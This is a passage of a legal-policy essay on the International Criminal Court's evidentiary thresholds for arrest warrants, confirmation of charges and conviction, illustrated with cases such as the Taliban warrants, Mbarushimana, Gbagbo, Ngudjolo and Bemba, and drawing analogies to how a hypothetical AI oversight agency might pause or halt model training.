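Recent warrants in the Afghanistan investigation show what kind of evidence meets the threshold. In January 2025 Karim Khan, then the Prosecutor, applied for warrants to arrest Haibatullah Akhundzada, the Taliban's supreme leader, and Abdul Hakim Haqqani, the head of Afghanistan's Supreme Court. The judges issued both on 8 July 2025, and in September they issued two more, for the education minister and the minister of higher education. According to ICC (2026), they ordered all four warrants unsealed on 5 October 2026.

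The charge is persecution, a crime against humanity that consists of severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to. ABC News' *ICC will unseal warrants for 4 Taliban leaders wanted on gender persecution* (2026) reports that since the Taliban took power in August 2021, they have barred women from many jobs, most public spaces and education beyond the sixth grade. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four men had ordered, induced or solicited persecution of girls and women, of people who did not conform to the Taliban's policy on gender, and of anyone the Taliban saw as an ally of these groups.

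In the ICC's *Warrant of arrest for Haibatullah Akhundzada* (2026), the judges list the main kinds of evidence behind these findings:

- witness statements
- decrees and other instructions that the Taliban issued
- official Taliban statements and media releases
- reports from United Nations bodies
- other open-source information, including social media.

Khan had also mentioned expert testimony and forensic reports when he applied, according to UN Geneva (2025).

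Much of the evidence came from the suspects' own government. The Taliban had written down and published many of their rules for women, whereas in Darfur the Prosecutor had to infer a hidden purpose from the way soldiers behaved. The judges also described the Taliban as a centralised hierarchy in which the supreme leader, Akhundzada, has the final say, which makes it easier to hold him responsible for those rules. Discrimination is also easier to infer than an intention to destroy a group. Even the majority that rejected the genocide charges in 2009 saw some sign of an intent to persecute in the Sudanese government's statements.

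The decrees could not prove the whole case. Persecution is a crime under the Statute only if it is connected with other crimes, and here the judges pointed to murder, imprisonment, torture, rape and enforced disappearance. Governments seldom publish orders for such crimes, so evidence of them is more likely to come from witnesses and outside investigators.

An AI agency's evidence might divide in the same way. Company records could show what a developer had planned and approved, but evidence of what its staff had concealed would have to come from employees or inspectors.

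The case also fits the third reason for an arrest, preventing further crimes. The judges believed that the persecution had continued until at least 20 January 2025, three days before Khan's application, and it followed from a government policy. But an arrest is unlikely while the Taliban control the country. Gavira Díaz and Martini (2025) explain in *The Nuremberg Academy contextualises the ICC arrest warrants against Taliban leaders* that the judges made the existence of the first two warrants public partly to deter further violations, while keeping the warrants themselves sealed to protect victims and the proceedings.

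### Hearing only the Prosecutor

No lawyer spoke for Akhundzada before the judges issued the warrant. A redacted version of the application became public the day the Prosecutor filed it, but the full version was available only to the Prosecutor's side. The judges sent the warrant only to the Prosecutor. The ICC's *Warrant of arrest for Abdul Hakim Haqqani* (2026) also followed an application involving only the Prosecutor's side.

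The main reasons for keeping a warrant secret are to prevent the suspect from fleeing and to protect witnesses. The Court's first warrants, against leaders of a Ugandan rebel group, stayed sealed from July to October 2005 while officials arranged protection for victims and witnesses. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already used sealed warrants to catch suspects off guard. The practice was controversial at first, but Hall and Ryngaert judge that it proved effective.

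The drawback is that the judges see mainly what the Prosecutor chooses to give them. Article 54 requires the Prosecutor to investigate evidence of innocence as thoroughly as evidence of guilt, but Article 58 only requires the application to summarise the evidence that establishes reasonable grounds, not the evidence against them. Judges can request more material, as they did in 2008 over the obstruction of aid in Darfur, but they cannot easily request a document they don't know exists.

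The lack of a defence also makes the judges' role harder. In 2009 the majority did much of what a defence lawyer would have done, by looking for other explanations of each piece of evidence. Lawyers for the victims called this an "overly critical evaluation". But someone has to test the Prosecutor's account, and at this stage only the judges can. Since the 2010 ruling, a reasonable innocent explanation is no longer enough to defeat the application. Judges still need to look for such explanations, because some may be strong enough to make the Prosecutor's account unreasonable.

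Judges partly make up for hearing only one side by leaving some questions open. In Akhundzada's case, they found that the Court had jurisdiction, without prejudice to any later ruling, and chose not to decide whether the case was admissible. But they settled one disputed point of law for the purposes of the warrant, reading "gender" in the Statute to include social roles and expectations as well as biological sex. A defence lawyer would probably have contested that reading, because the charges concerning people's sexuality and gender identity depend heavily on it.

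One-sided hearings also affect which mistakes the Court corrects first. The Prosecutor learns at once if the judges wrongly refuse a warrant and can seek permission to appeal, but a suspect may not learn of a wrongly issued sealed warrant until the arrest. Even the Prosecutor's appeal over al-Bashir took eleven months from refusal to judgment, and an AI developer could finish training a dangerous model in far less time.

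An AI agency would sometimes have good reason to act without warning too, since a developer that knew of a coming inspection could delete records or copy a model to another site. Its judges could then hear from an independent lawyer who had seen the secret evidence and would argue against the inspectors. The appeal judges did something similar when they let the two Sudanese organisations argue against the Prosecutor, although neither represented al-Bashir. If the agency ordered a pause without warning, it could give the developer a hearing within days and lift the pause if the developer rebutted the inspectors' case.

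## Sending a suspect to trial: substantial grounds to believe

The confirmation hearing is the suspect's first real chance after arrest to answer the Prosecutor's evidence. Article 61 of the Statute requires a Pre-Trial Chamber to hold one within a reasonable time after the suspect reaches the Court. For each charge, the judges must decide whether the evidence is sufficient to establish substantial grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. They don't decide guilt at this stage. If they confirm a charge, the suspect faces a trial that may last for years.

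### How the hearing works

Before the hearing, the Prosecutor must give the defence a document setting out the charges and a list of the evidence behind them, so that the defence knows what it has to answer. In ICC (2006), a ruling in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a judge decided that the two sides should exchange evidence directly and that the Prosecutor must also file with the judges whatever he planned to use at the hearing. Under Article 67, the Prosecutor must hand over evidence that points to innocence or that may undermine the prosecution's witnesses.

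This exchange, called disclosure, can take much longer than the hearing. One example is the case of Callixte Mbarushimana, who lived in Paris and was the executive secretary of the FDLR, a Rwandan militia in eastern Congo. According to ICC (2011), the judges planned his hearing for July 2011 but postponed it twice, first because the Prosecutor needed time to go through electronic files from Mbarushimana's home, and then because the defence needed witness interviews in a language Mbarushimana understood. The hearing took place in September and lasted less than a week. Afterwards, the Prosecutor told the judges about information that might cast doubt on one witness's account, and they did not rely on that statement.

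Much of the evidence the defence must challenge at the hearing is on paper, and some of it may be summaries of evidence from witnesses the defence cannot identify. In Lubanga's case, the pre-trial judges let the Prosecutor withhold the names of sixteen witnesses. The appeal judges overturned that decision about two weeks after the hearing ended, because the pre-trial judges had not properly explained why the secrecy was necessary. They did not rule out anonymous summaries, which can protect witnesses from reprisals. But a defence lawyer who doesn't know who a witness is can't show that the witness had a grudge or was somewhere else at the time.

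The judges have 60 days after the hearing to choose among three outcomes:

- They can confirm the charges that have enough evidence and send the suspect to trial on them.
- They can decline to confirm the charges that do not, although the Prosecutor may come back later with additional evidence.
- They can adjourn the hearing and ask the Prosecutor to consider providing more evidence, investigating further, or changing a charge because the evidence seems to show a different crime.

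### "Concrete and tangible proof"

The judges in Lubanga's case were the first to have to define "substantial grounds". Lubanga faced charges of recruiting children under fifteen into his militia and using them to fight. The ICC's *Décision sur la confirmation des charges* (2007) records what each side proposed. The Prosecutor proposed requiring credible evidence that would be a solid enough basis for a finding of guilt if the defence had no valid answer to it. The defence wanted the standard to require evidence from which one could reasonably conclude that Lubanga was guilty.

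The judges turned instead to the European Court of Human Rights, which uses almost the same phrase when deciding whether a state may extradite someone. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), that court asked whether there were substantial grounds for believing that a murder suspect would face a real risk of inhuman treatment in the United States. In a later case, three of its judges took the phrase to mean "strong grounds for believing". The ICC judges adopted this reading and built their own test on it, which requires the Prosecutor to offer "concrete and tangible proof demonstrating a clear line of reasoning" behind the specific allegations. Human Rights Watch's *Confirmation of Charges* explains that the judges assess the evidence as a whole and then decide whether the allegations are solid enough for a trial.

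The ICC applies the phrase to past crimes, but the European test it comes from concerned something that had not yet happened, which suggests that the same standard could also work for predictions. The judges in *Soering* needed strong evidence of a real risk that the man would suffer if he were extradited, but they did not need to be sure that he would. An AI agreement could likewise require inspectors to present strong evidence of a real risk before they could extend a pause.

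In the earlier example, a colonel closed the roads out of a village before other soldiers shot forty people there. The road closures might be enough for an arrest warrant, but the judges would want more before sending him to trial, such as a radio log in which he tells the other unit that the roads are closed, and a statement from a sergeant who heard him discussing the attack. This concrete evidence links the roadblocks, step by step, to the colonel's knowledge of the plan. His lawyers might still defeat the charge at the hearing if duty records showed that the sergeant was in another town that day. If they lost at the hearing, they might win at trial, where they could question the sergeant in person.

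Later judges have kept this test. In 2009 a Pre-Trial Chamber added that "substantial" means solid and real as opposed to imaginary, but this clarifies little. The test describes the form the Prosecutor's case must take but not how much doubt it may leave. The judges in 2007 also said they would examine all the evidence rigorously and ask whether they were "thoroughly satisfied" that the allegations were strong enough for a trial. This somewhat resembles the formula that caused trouble in the al-Bashir case, but it is clearer here that the judges must be sure the case deserves a trial, not that the suspect is guilty.

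In April 2026, the judges in Duterte's case restated the standard in the ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). They again required concrete and tangible proof, and said that the hearing protects suspects from accusations based on "mere theory or suspicion". But they did not repeat the promise of rigorous scrutiny or the phrase "thoroughly satisfied". They also required the clear line of reasoning to support "the charges", whereas in 2007 it had to support the Prosecutor's specific allegations. These changes would mean little on their own, but they fit a wider change in how closely judges examine a case at this stage.

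### A quick filter or a demanding gate

Some judges and prosecutors think the hearing should be a quick filter that only keeps baseless accusations out of the courtroom. The judges at the hearing mostly have written statements and summaries, so they cannot watch a witness answer a difficult question and cannot reliably judge who is lying. If they try anyway, the Prosecutor will have to bring more witnesses to the hearing as a precaution. Those witnesses will be in danger sooner, and the Court will hear the same evidence twice while the suspect waits in detention. Judges at the Court have warned for years against such a "mini-trial". If a suspect is wrongly sent to trial, the trial judges can also correct the mistake by acquitting.

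On the other view, the hearing should test the evidence strictly, and the Prosecutor should arrive nearly ready for trial. A trial is a heavy burden even for a person whom the judges eventually acquit, and it costs the Court a great deal and raises victims' hopes. The suspect's right to challenge the evidence means little if the judges have to believe the Prosecutor's witnesses regardless. The Statute also sets a higher threshold at this stage than for a warrant, and that threshold would have little effect if judges took the evidence at face value. A Prosecutor who expects hard questions at the hearing has a good reason to finish investigating first.

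How strict the review at the hearing should be depends largely on whether evidence usually gets stronger or weaker before trial. A strict review will stop cases that would have succeeded if investigators keep finding more evidence and witnesses become more convincing when they testify in person, but a quick review will let through cases that later collapse if witnesses withdraw or contradict themselves.

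In practice, judges have often done more than filter. In *Proactive Gatekeepers*, Courtney and Kaoutzanis (2015) studied every confirmation decision up to April 2014 and found that judges regularly took on legal and factual questions they could have left for the trial. In 2008, for example, judges saw no value in accusing two militia leaders of being accessories when the two men were going to be tried together as principals. The judges in Duterte's case took the opposite approach, saying they would confirm every form of responsibility the evidence supported and let the trial judges choose among them.

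### Mbarushimana and the power to weigh evidence

The two views conflicted directly in Mbarushimana's case. French authorities surrendered him to the Court in January 2011. International Law Observer's *Callixte Mbarushimana Released from ICC Custody* (2011) lists thirteen counts against him, five of crimes against humanity and eight of war crimes, including murder, rape and torture. The Prosecutor argued, among other things, that Mbarushimana's press releases and radio messages had encouraged FDLR troops in eastern Congo.

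On 16 December 2011, two of the three judges declined to confirm any of the charges and ordered Mbarushimana's release. *Judges order immediate release of Callixte Mbarushimana* (2011) quotes their view that most of the press releases and speeches only praised and encouraged the troops, honoured the militia's leaders and fighters, or expressed optimism about its prospects. The majority found too little evidence that he had raised the troops' morale through these messages.

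The presiding judge, Sanji Monageng, disagreed. According to Maia (2012), she found enough evidence that the FDLR's leaders had ordered their men to create a humanitarian catastrophe, and thought the majority had misapplied the standard. But all three judges agreed that they were entitled to weigh the evidence and should be cautious with anything inconsistent or ambiguous.

The Prosecutor appealed against that shared assumption. He argued that judges at this stage should presume his witnesses to be credible and resolve every doubt and inference in his favour, unless the evidence was plainly unbelievable. He compared the hearing to the point in a trial at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia when the defence, before presenting its own case, could ask for an acquittal because the prosecution's case was too weak. Judges did not normally assess witnesses' credibility at that point. Mbarushimana's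 lawyers replied that judges weigh evidence at every stage, and that the Prosecutor's approach would reduce the hearing's standard to that of an arrest warrant.

In May 2012 the ICC appeal judges unanimously rejected the Prosecutor's argument, because the Statute lets a suspect dispute the evidence and someone has to resolve that dispute. They also looked at how the Statute was drafted. At the Yugoslav tribunal, a single judge approved charges without hearing the defence. The states drafting the Statute considered a similar procedure but chose a hearing before three judges, with the suspect present and able to answer. They also considered requiring only a *prima facie* case, meaning one that looks sufficient on its face, but replaced those words with "substantial grounds".

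The appeal judges also weren't persuaded that the Prosecutor needed more time. They said the investigation should be largely complete by the hearing, and a Prosecutor who isn't ready can ask for a postponement. This supports a demanding test for sending a suspect to trial, but the ruling set limits on it. Pre-trial judges don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the Prosecutor doesn't have to present more evidence than the threshold requires. Any view the judges form of a witness from documents is provisional, and they should take "great care" before finding a witness credible or not.

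The Prosecutor had challenged only the legal principle, so the ruling settled what judges may do but not whether the majority had done it well. If his approach had prevailed, Mbarushimana would probably have gone to trial and stayed in detention because of press releases that two judges thought mostly harmless. The only doubt about the releases was what they were meant to achieve, and the judges would have had to resolve it in the Prosecutor's favour. The demanding review before trial spared Mbarushimana that, but it also meant that the disputed evidence was never tested by live testimony. The appeal judges seem right on the law. Under the Prosecutor's reading, the defence would have had little reason to present evidence, since any inconsistency between its evidence and his would have counted in his favour.

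The judges in Duterte's case relied on this ruling, but mostly on its limits. The defence objected that some witnesses were confessed murderers, and that the Prosecutor had promised not to use their statements against them at the Court. The judges declined to exclude or discount these statements automatically. They pointed out that the promise would lapse if a witness lied, and left any detailed assessment of credibility to the trial. They also accepted hearsay, although it may carry less weight. The defence also cited speeches and documents containing instructions to the police to use lethal force only in self-defence. The judges resolved this ambiguity against the suspect, noting that the same speeches and documents contained explicit instructions to kill unlawfully, so the references to lawful conduct did not settle what he had intended.

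They also kept their decision to 50 pages, compared with 150 for the majority's decision on Mbarushimana. They made no separate findings of fact, and treated the dates, places and numbers of victims as provisional. The Court therefore still has the power it confirmed in 2012, but used it more sparingly in this case.

### Gbagbo and the third outcome

Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, refused to concede defeat in the November 2010 election. About 3,000 people died in the four months of fighting that followed, according to Capital FM's *ICC wants more evidence before charging Ivory Coast's Gbagbo* (2013). The Prosecutor charged him with crimes against humanity: murder, rape and other sexual violence, other inhumane acts, and persecution.

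After a hearing in February 2013, the judges postponed deciding whether to send Laurent Gbagbo to trial. In the ICC's *Decision adjourning the hearing on the confirmation of charges* (2013), a majority found the evidence "apparently insufficient", but not so weak that they had to decline the charges. REDRESS's *ICC postpones decision on former Ivorian president's trial* reports that they thought the Prosecutor had relied too heavily on press articles and on reports by the United Nations and non-governmental organisations. Reports of this kind had been enough to open the investigation in Kenya, but to send a particular person to trial, the Prosecutor needed evidence from sources closer to the events.

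The majority also required each incident the Prosecutor used to show an attack on civilians to meet the threshold separately. This made the threshold harder to reach without changing its wording. A Prosecutor with weak evidence for each of forty killings in different places might have strong evidence of a campaign of killing, but under this rule could less easily use the killings to support one another. In Duterte's case, by contrast, the judges treated the listed killings as examples of a larger pattern and accepted that others could come to light before the trial.

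The two judges in the Gbagbo majority were Hans-Peter Kaul, who had warned in the Kenya case against accepting fragmentary information, and Christine Van den Wyngaert. The presiding judge, Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, dissented, as an ICC press release noted. She thought the majority was demanding more than the Statute requires at this stage. She had also been one of the five appeal judges in Mbarushimana's case, but a judge can accept that pre-trial judges may weigh evidence and still think they are weighing it too strictly.

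The majority gave the Prosecutor until 15 November 2013 to produce new evidence, and the defence a month to respond. The Prosecutor appealed but lost, as the ICC's *Gbagbo case* (2013) records. On 12 June 2014 the judges confirmed the charges, again by two votes to one. This time Van den Wyngaert dissented, because she still considered the evidence of Gbagbo's own responsibility too weak. Fernández de Gurmendi was now in the majority, and another judge had replaced Kaul. The additional evidence probably contributed to the different outcome, but the change of judges may have too.

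A quick filter would have sent Gbagbo to trial in 2013, a year earlier and on weaker evidence. Under a more demanding gate, the judges would have declined to confirm the charges in 2013, or in 2014 if they had shared Van den Wyngaert's view of the evidence, and he would have gone free unless the Prosecutor brought a stronger case. The trial judges eventually acquitted him after he had spent years in detention, which favours the more demanding gate in this case, though it doesn't prove that the 2014 decision was a mistake.

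### Why adjourn?

If judges could not adjourn, they would have to either confirm or decline the charges in a serious but incomplete case. Confirming them in the hope that the evidence improved would tempt judges to lower the threshold for grave crimes. If they declined the charges, they would release someone who might well be guilty, even though the Prosecutor might be able to fill the gaps in the evidence within months. Adjourning lets them leave the threshold where it is and ask for the missing evidence. They can also adjourn on one charge, or even one element of a charge, while deciding the rest. In 2009 judges adjourned the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba to let the Prosecutor consider amending the charges, and three months later they confirmed most of them.

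When judges adjourn, they also tell the Prosecutor what is missing. Courtney and Kaoutzanis note that in Gbagbo's case the judges asked for more evidence on a wide range of issues. Judges who refuse to send a case to trial can also explain what was wrong with it, but the Prosecutor then has no suspect in custody and no deadline for responding.

An adjournment gives the Prosecutor, who bears the burden of proof and has failed to meet the threshold, a second chance while the suspect remains in detention. The Prosecutor could also try again if the judges declined to confirm the charges, so the main practical difference is whether the suspect is free in the meantime. Mbarushimana was released after the judges declined to confirm the charges against him, while Gbagbo stayed in detention during the adjournment in his case. An adjournment is therefore easiest to justify when the missing evidence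 is specific and the Prosecutor can realistically obtain it soon, and much harder to justify when the judges only hope that more evidence will emerge.

An AI agency could use the same device at the end of a temporary pause. Suppose inspectors had found that a model could help someone disable a power grid, but had tested it only with its safeguards switched off. A panel might think this evidence too weak for a lasting halt but too serious to let training resume. It could extend the pause for, say, sixty days and ask for tests with the safeguards on. The agency could also put some questions to the developer, which would hold most of the evidence, whereas the ICC cannot require a suspect to fill gaps in the Prosecutor's case. The agreement would need to limit the number of extensions and end the pause if the inspectors still lacked the evidence for a lasting halt. Otherwise the agency could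 halt training without that evidence by repeatedly extending the pause.

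## Convicting: proof beyond reasonable doubt

Judges at the Court may convict only if the evidence convinces them of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Article 66 of the Statute sets this threshold, puts the burden of proof on the Prosecutor and requires everyone to presume the accused innocent until proved guilty. Article 67 adds that the accused has no "onus of rebuttal", so they can be acquitted without presenting any evidence. If the accused pleads guilty, the judges must still check that the facts support the plea, and the trial goes ahead if the facts don't.

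### What counts as a reasonable doubt

When the appeal judges upheld the acquittal of the Congolese militia commander Mathieu Ngudjolo, they borrowed a description of reasonable doubt from the international tribunal for Rwanda (ICC, 2015). A reasonable doubt must be logical and arise from the evidence, including any gaps or contradictions in it, and not from imagination, sympathy or prejudice. The possibility that someone bribed every witness is not enough if nothing suggests that anyone did.

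The Prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt only the elements of the crime, how the accused is responsible for it, and any other fact without which the judges could not convict. In the case of the colonel who closed the roads out of a village before other soldiers shot forty people there, the Prosecutor would have to prove that the soldiers killed the villagers and that the colonel knew they were going to. The time the soldiers arrived would need the same proof only if the case against the colonel depended on it.

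The Prosecutor often relies on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which the judges can infer guilt. At trial, guilt must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, unlike at the warrant stage in al-Bashir's case. The Statute doesn't spell out this rule, but it follows from the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

An acquittal means only that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The trial judges in Ngudjolo's case added that finding an event unproven did not necessarily mean they questioned whether it had happened. The appeal judges called such remarks unnecessary and wrong in law, since a trial court only has to decide whether the evidence proves a fact.

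### Item by item, or as a whole?

Article 74 requires trial judges to base their decision on their "evaluation of the evidence and the entire proceedings". They must all attend every stage of the trial and give full written reasons for their decision. They can't convict anyone of conduct outside the charges. If they cannot agree, the majority decides, so two judges can convict a person whose guilt the third doubts. The Statute doesn't explain how such a conviction meets the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

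The threshold applies to facts, not to each piece of evidence. Judges who threw out every document and witness that did not prove guilt by itself would acquit in almost every circumstantial case. They can avoid this by assessing how reliable each item is and then deciding what the evidence proves as a whole.

Suppose the only dispute is whether the colonel knew about the shooting in advance, and that without further evidence the judges would put the chance at one in five. The Prosecutor then produces five items:

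- A telephone record shows that he called the officer who led the shooting that morning.
- His driver heard him say that the village would cause no more trouble.
- A clerk remembers him cancelling the next day's meeting with the village elders.
- A farmer saw him waiting on a hill above the village before the soldiers arrived.
- A medic testifies that he told her to keep the ambulance at the base.

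Each item has an innocent explanation, but suppose each is three times as likely if he knew as if he didn't. Any one of them would raise the chance that he knew from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, far too low for a conviction. All five together would raise it to about 98 per cent, because each triples the odds, taking them from 1:4 to 243:4. The Court attaches no percentage to reasonable doubt and its judges don't calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows how a judge could reject each item as inconclusive and still be wrong to acquit.

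The result depends on the items being independent. Suppose investigators find that one sergeant supplied the telephone record and told the driver, the clerk, the farmer and the medic what to say. If he is lying, all five items are unreliable, so together they are worth little more than one item, and the chance falls back to about 43 per cent. An innocent explanation that covers several items has a similar effect. If the colonel was planning a raid on rebels, he would have had reason to call the officer, cancel the meeting and watch from the hill.

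AI inspectors would face the same problem if three governments reported a secret data centre after hearing about it from the same defector. The inspectors would need to know where each report came from before treating the three as separate pieces of evidence.

ICC judges have taken a strict view of when one piece of evidence corroborates another. In the case of Laurent Gbagbo and his ally Charles Blé Goudé, the trial judge Geoffrey Henderson wrote that corroboration occurs only when two pieces of evidence "independently confirm the same fact". The Prosecutor called this too rigid and pointed out that the Rwanda tribunal had also accepted testimony about a sequence of linked facts. In the ICC's *Judgment in the appeal of the Prosecutor against Trial Chamber I's decision* (2021), the appeal judges found no error in Henderson's approach. Witnesses may describe an event differently, but they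 must confirm the same fact. Evidence of one killing doesn't necessarily corroborate evidence of another nearby.

That is sound for individual incidents, because a shooting on Monday doesn't prove that there was another on Tuesday. But if soldiers killed people in the same way in ten villages, that is good evidence that someone planned it, even though no killing corroborates any other. Judges who used the rule on corroboration to ignore such a pattern would again be making the mistake of assessing each item of evidence in isolation.

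### Ngudjolo and the missing month

On 24 February 2003, militias attacked Bogoro, a village in eastern Congo where Thomas Lubanga's militia had a camp. The Prosecutor accused Ngudjolo of commanding the attackers who came from an area called Bedu-Ezekere. In December 2012 the trial judges acquitted him because they weren't sure that he was already their commander on that day. The appeal judges upheld the acquittal by three votes to two, according to International Justice Monitor's *ICC Appeals Chamber Upholds Ngudjolo's Acquittal*.

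Ngudjolo certainly held a senior post by late March 2003, but International Justice Monitor explains that the trial judges did not accept this as proof that he had been the leader a month earlier. The ICC appeal judgment goes through the rest of the evidence:

- Ngudjolo had told a United Nations investigator that he organised the attack. The judges believed her account of the conversation, but thought he might have been boasting to get a higher rank in the national army. Another militia leader testified that he himself had falsely claimed responsibility for the same attack on the radio.
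- Ngudjolo later told a Congolese prosecutor that he had led a different operation, in the town of Bunia, and didn't mention Bogoro.
- A captain who had defended Bogoro said that everyone knew Ngudjolo was in command, but he was repeating what unnamed people had told him.
- A letter asking for money to buy soap carried the stamp of a militia headquarters, which suggested an organised command before the attack. Only one witness could explain the stamp, and the judges didn't believe him.
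- Another witness also reported a confession by Ngudjolo, but he claimed to have walked about 100 kilometres in a day despite having trouble walking.

The Prosecutor appealed, arguing that the trial judges had demanded certainty and looked at the evidence in isolation. The trial judges had written that another explanation could not "necessarily be entirely discounted", and the appeal judges admitted that these words, read alone, could suggest too strict a standard. But they found the trial judges' conclusion reasonable because the evidence was hearsay, very general or only circumstantial. They did not ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion themselves.

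The soap letter shows how hard it can be to separate the two methods of assessment. The Prosecutor argued that the letter and two of her witnesses supported one another, and that the trial judges were wrong to reject the witnesses first and then give the letter little weight because nothing reliable supported it. The appeal judges replied that the trial judges had other reasons to disbelieve those witnesses, and that corroboration cannot add reliability to testimony that has none. This is right when testimony is worthless, but corroboration can strengthen testimony that is merely doubtful, so judges should look at the supporting evidence before deciding which kind they have.

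Judges Ekaterina Trendafilova and Cuno Tarfusser dissented. They accused the majority of turning a blind eye and thought that a new trial was necessary.

The acquittal was defensible but close. The witnesses who called Ngudjolo the leader had not been in Bedu-Ezekere before the attack. He was a prominent commander soon afterwards, so they could all have made the same mistake about when he took charge, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But Ngudjolo's statement to the investigator didn't depend on them, and the Prosecutor had reason to complain that the judges discounted it by citing a motive that the defence had not offered for that conversation.

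### Stopping a trial halfway

A trial at the Court can end before the defence has presented any evidence. Once the Prosecutor has finished presenting evidence, the accused may ask the judges to rule that there is no case to answer. Under the test the ICC appeal judges set in 2021, the trial judges must acquit the accused or dismiss a charge if the evidence so far is "insufficient in law to sustain a conviction". They assess the evidence against the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

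The appeal judges justified applying the final threshold halfway through the trial with an argument by the Australian judge Harold Glass. If the judges used a lower threshold and let the trial continue, the defence could call no evidence and ask for a verdict. The judges would then have to acquit on the same evidence they had just found capable of supporting a conviction.

The appeal judges also answered the worry that trial judges who rejected such a request would already have decided to convict. They reasoned that the trial judges would have assessed only one side's evidence by then, and that a case that seems strong at that point often looks different once the other side has replied.

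The harder problem is whether the judges may decide at this stage that a witness is unreliable. In countries with juries, judges mostly leave that to the jury. The ICC has no juries, so the judges who hear the request will also give the verdict. The appeal judges saw no point in continuing a trial if those judges already found the evidence unconvincing. They said judges should consider the Prosecutor's evidence in "its best light", but this doesn't mean ignoring weaknesses that came out when the defence questioned witnesses.

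#### Ruto and Sang

The first judges to use the procedure changed their approach during the case. William Ruto, then Kenya's deputy president, and the radio presenter Joshua Sang were on trial over the violence after the 2007 election. At first the judges said they would not assess witnesses' credibility at the halfway point unless the evidence was "incapable of belief". In April 2016 two of the three judges, Chile Eboe-Osuji and Robert Fremr, ended the trial, and by then both thought it made little sense to ignore the quality of the evidence.

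The Prosecutor lacked reliable proof of the organised network that had supposedly planned the attacks. Reports of planning meetings had been enough to open the investigation in 2010, but at trial the Prosecutor needed people who could testify about those meetings. Important witnesses had withdrawn or changed their accounts amid interference. The majority dismissed the charges without acquitting the two men, so the Prosecutor could bring them again. The third judge, Olga Herrera Carbuccia, thought the trial should have continued because a reasonable court could still convict on the remaining evidence.

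#### Gbagbo and Blé Goudé

Herrera Carbuccia was outvoted again in January 2019, when Tarfusser and Henderson acquitted Gbagbo and Blé Goudé of crimes against humanity at the same point in their trial. After almost three years of hearings, Tarfusser saw no evidence linking either man to the crimes. Both judges found that the Prosecutor's account was one-sided and often conflicted with her own evidence. They also doubted that many of her documents were authentic, and thought most of them would have failed even a basic admissibility test in many national courts.

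Herrera Carbuccia dissented (ICC, 2019), objecting both to the acquittal and to the majority's announcing it without giving reasons. The written reasons came six months later. The Prosecutor then argued that the two judges in the majority had never agreed on a standard of proof. Tarfusser's own statements helped her argument, because he said in court the day after the acquittal that the majority had not applied proof beyond reasonable doubt, but later wrote that it was the only standard for ending a trial.

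On 31 March 2021 the appeal judges upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. The majority conceded that Tarfusser's statements seemed contradictory, but held that this had made no difference, because he and Henderson agreed that the evidence was "exceptionally weak" and would have failed any standard. The dissenting judges, Luz Ibáñez and Solomy Bossa, found serious errors that had materially affected the decision, and would have ordered a new trial (ICC, 2021).

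The majority's answer is persuasive if the evidence was that weak, but it would not work in a closer case, where the choice of standard could decide the outcome. Public International Law & Policy Group's *Gbagbo and Blé Goudé Acquittal* welcomes the ruling because earlier decisions had left the standard unclear.

An AI panel could also end a case halfway. Once an agency seeking a lasting halt had presented all its evidence, the panel could ask whether that evidence would justify the halt if the developer said nothing. If it would not, the panel could refuse the halt without making the developer answer. At the ICC, this procedure brought Gbagbo only partial relief, since he had already been in custody for more than seven years.

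### Bemba and the power to overturn a conviction

Troops from Jean-Pierre Bemba's militia crossed into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president, and murdered, raped and looted there. In March 2016 the trial judges found the evidence sufficient to convict Bemba as the troops' commander, and they later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the appeal judges overturned the conviction by three votes to two.

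Article 28 of the Statute makes a commander responsible for crimes by troops under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish them. According to the law professor Leila Sadat, the majority thought that the trial judges should have assessed which measures were open to Bemba at the time, and found seven errors in what they did instead. The majority criticised them for paying too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country from a distance. On this view, the Prosecutor had proved that the soldiers committed crimes but not that Bemba had failed to do what he reasonably could. The majority also held that the conviction included crimes outside the charges, which Article 74 forbids.

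The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018) argues that the conviction should have been upheld and that the majority used the evidence selectively. The two judges also disagreed with the majority about how far appeal judges should defer to a trial court. Until Bemba, appeal judges had generally left a finding of fact alone unless no reasonable trial court could have made it, but the majority was willing to overturn a finding that an appeal judge could reasonably doubt.

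The majority had a good argument, because if guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, it is hard to uphold a conviction that the appeal judges reasonably doubt. But the trial judges had listened to witnesses for years, while the appeal judges mainly had transcripts and the passages the two sides chose to argue about. The majority's approach therefore seems easier to justify for inferences from documents or agreed facts, which appeal judges can assess just as well, than for decisions about which witness to believe.

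Both approaches can favour the accused. The appeal judges upheld Ngudjolo's acquittal partly because they deferred to the trial court, while those in Bemba's appeal acquitted him because they deferred less. Deferring more to acquittals than to convictions makes sense if a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal, but judges have not settled the matter in those terms. Eboe-Osuji, who had voted to acquit Bemba, was still arguing for a different idea of deference in his Gbagbo appeal opinion (ICC, 2021).

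### The convictions of 2025

In 2025 trial judges convicted three men in two cases. On 24 July they convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, senior figures in the anti-Balaka, a mainly Christian militia that attacked Muslims in the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014. Legalbrief's *Two former CAR officials jailed for war crimes* reports that Yekatom received 15 years in prison on 20 counts and Ngaïssona 12 years on 28 counts. On 6 October judges convicted Abd-Al-Rahman on 27 counts for crimes in Darfur. The ICC later sentenced him to 20 years, less the time he had been detained since June 2020.

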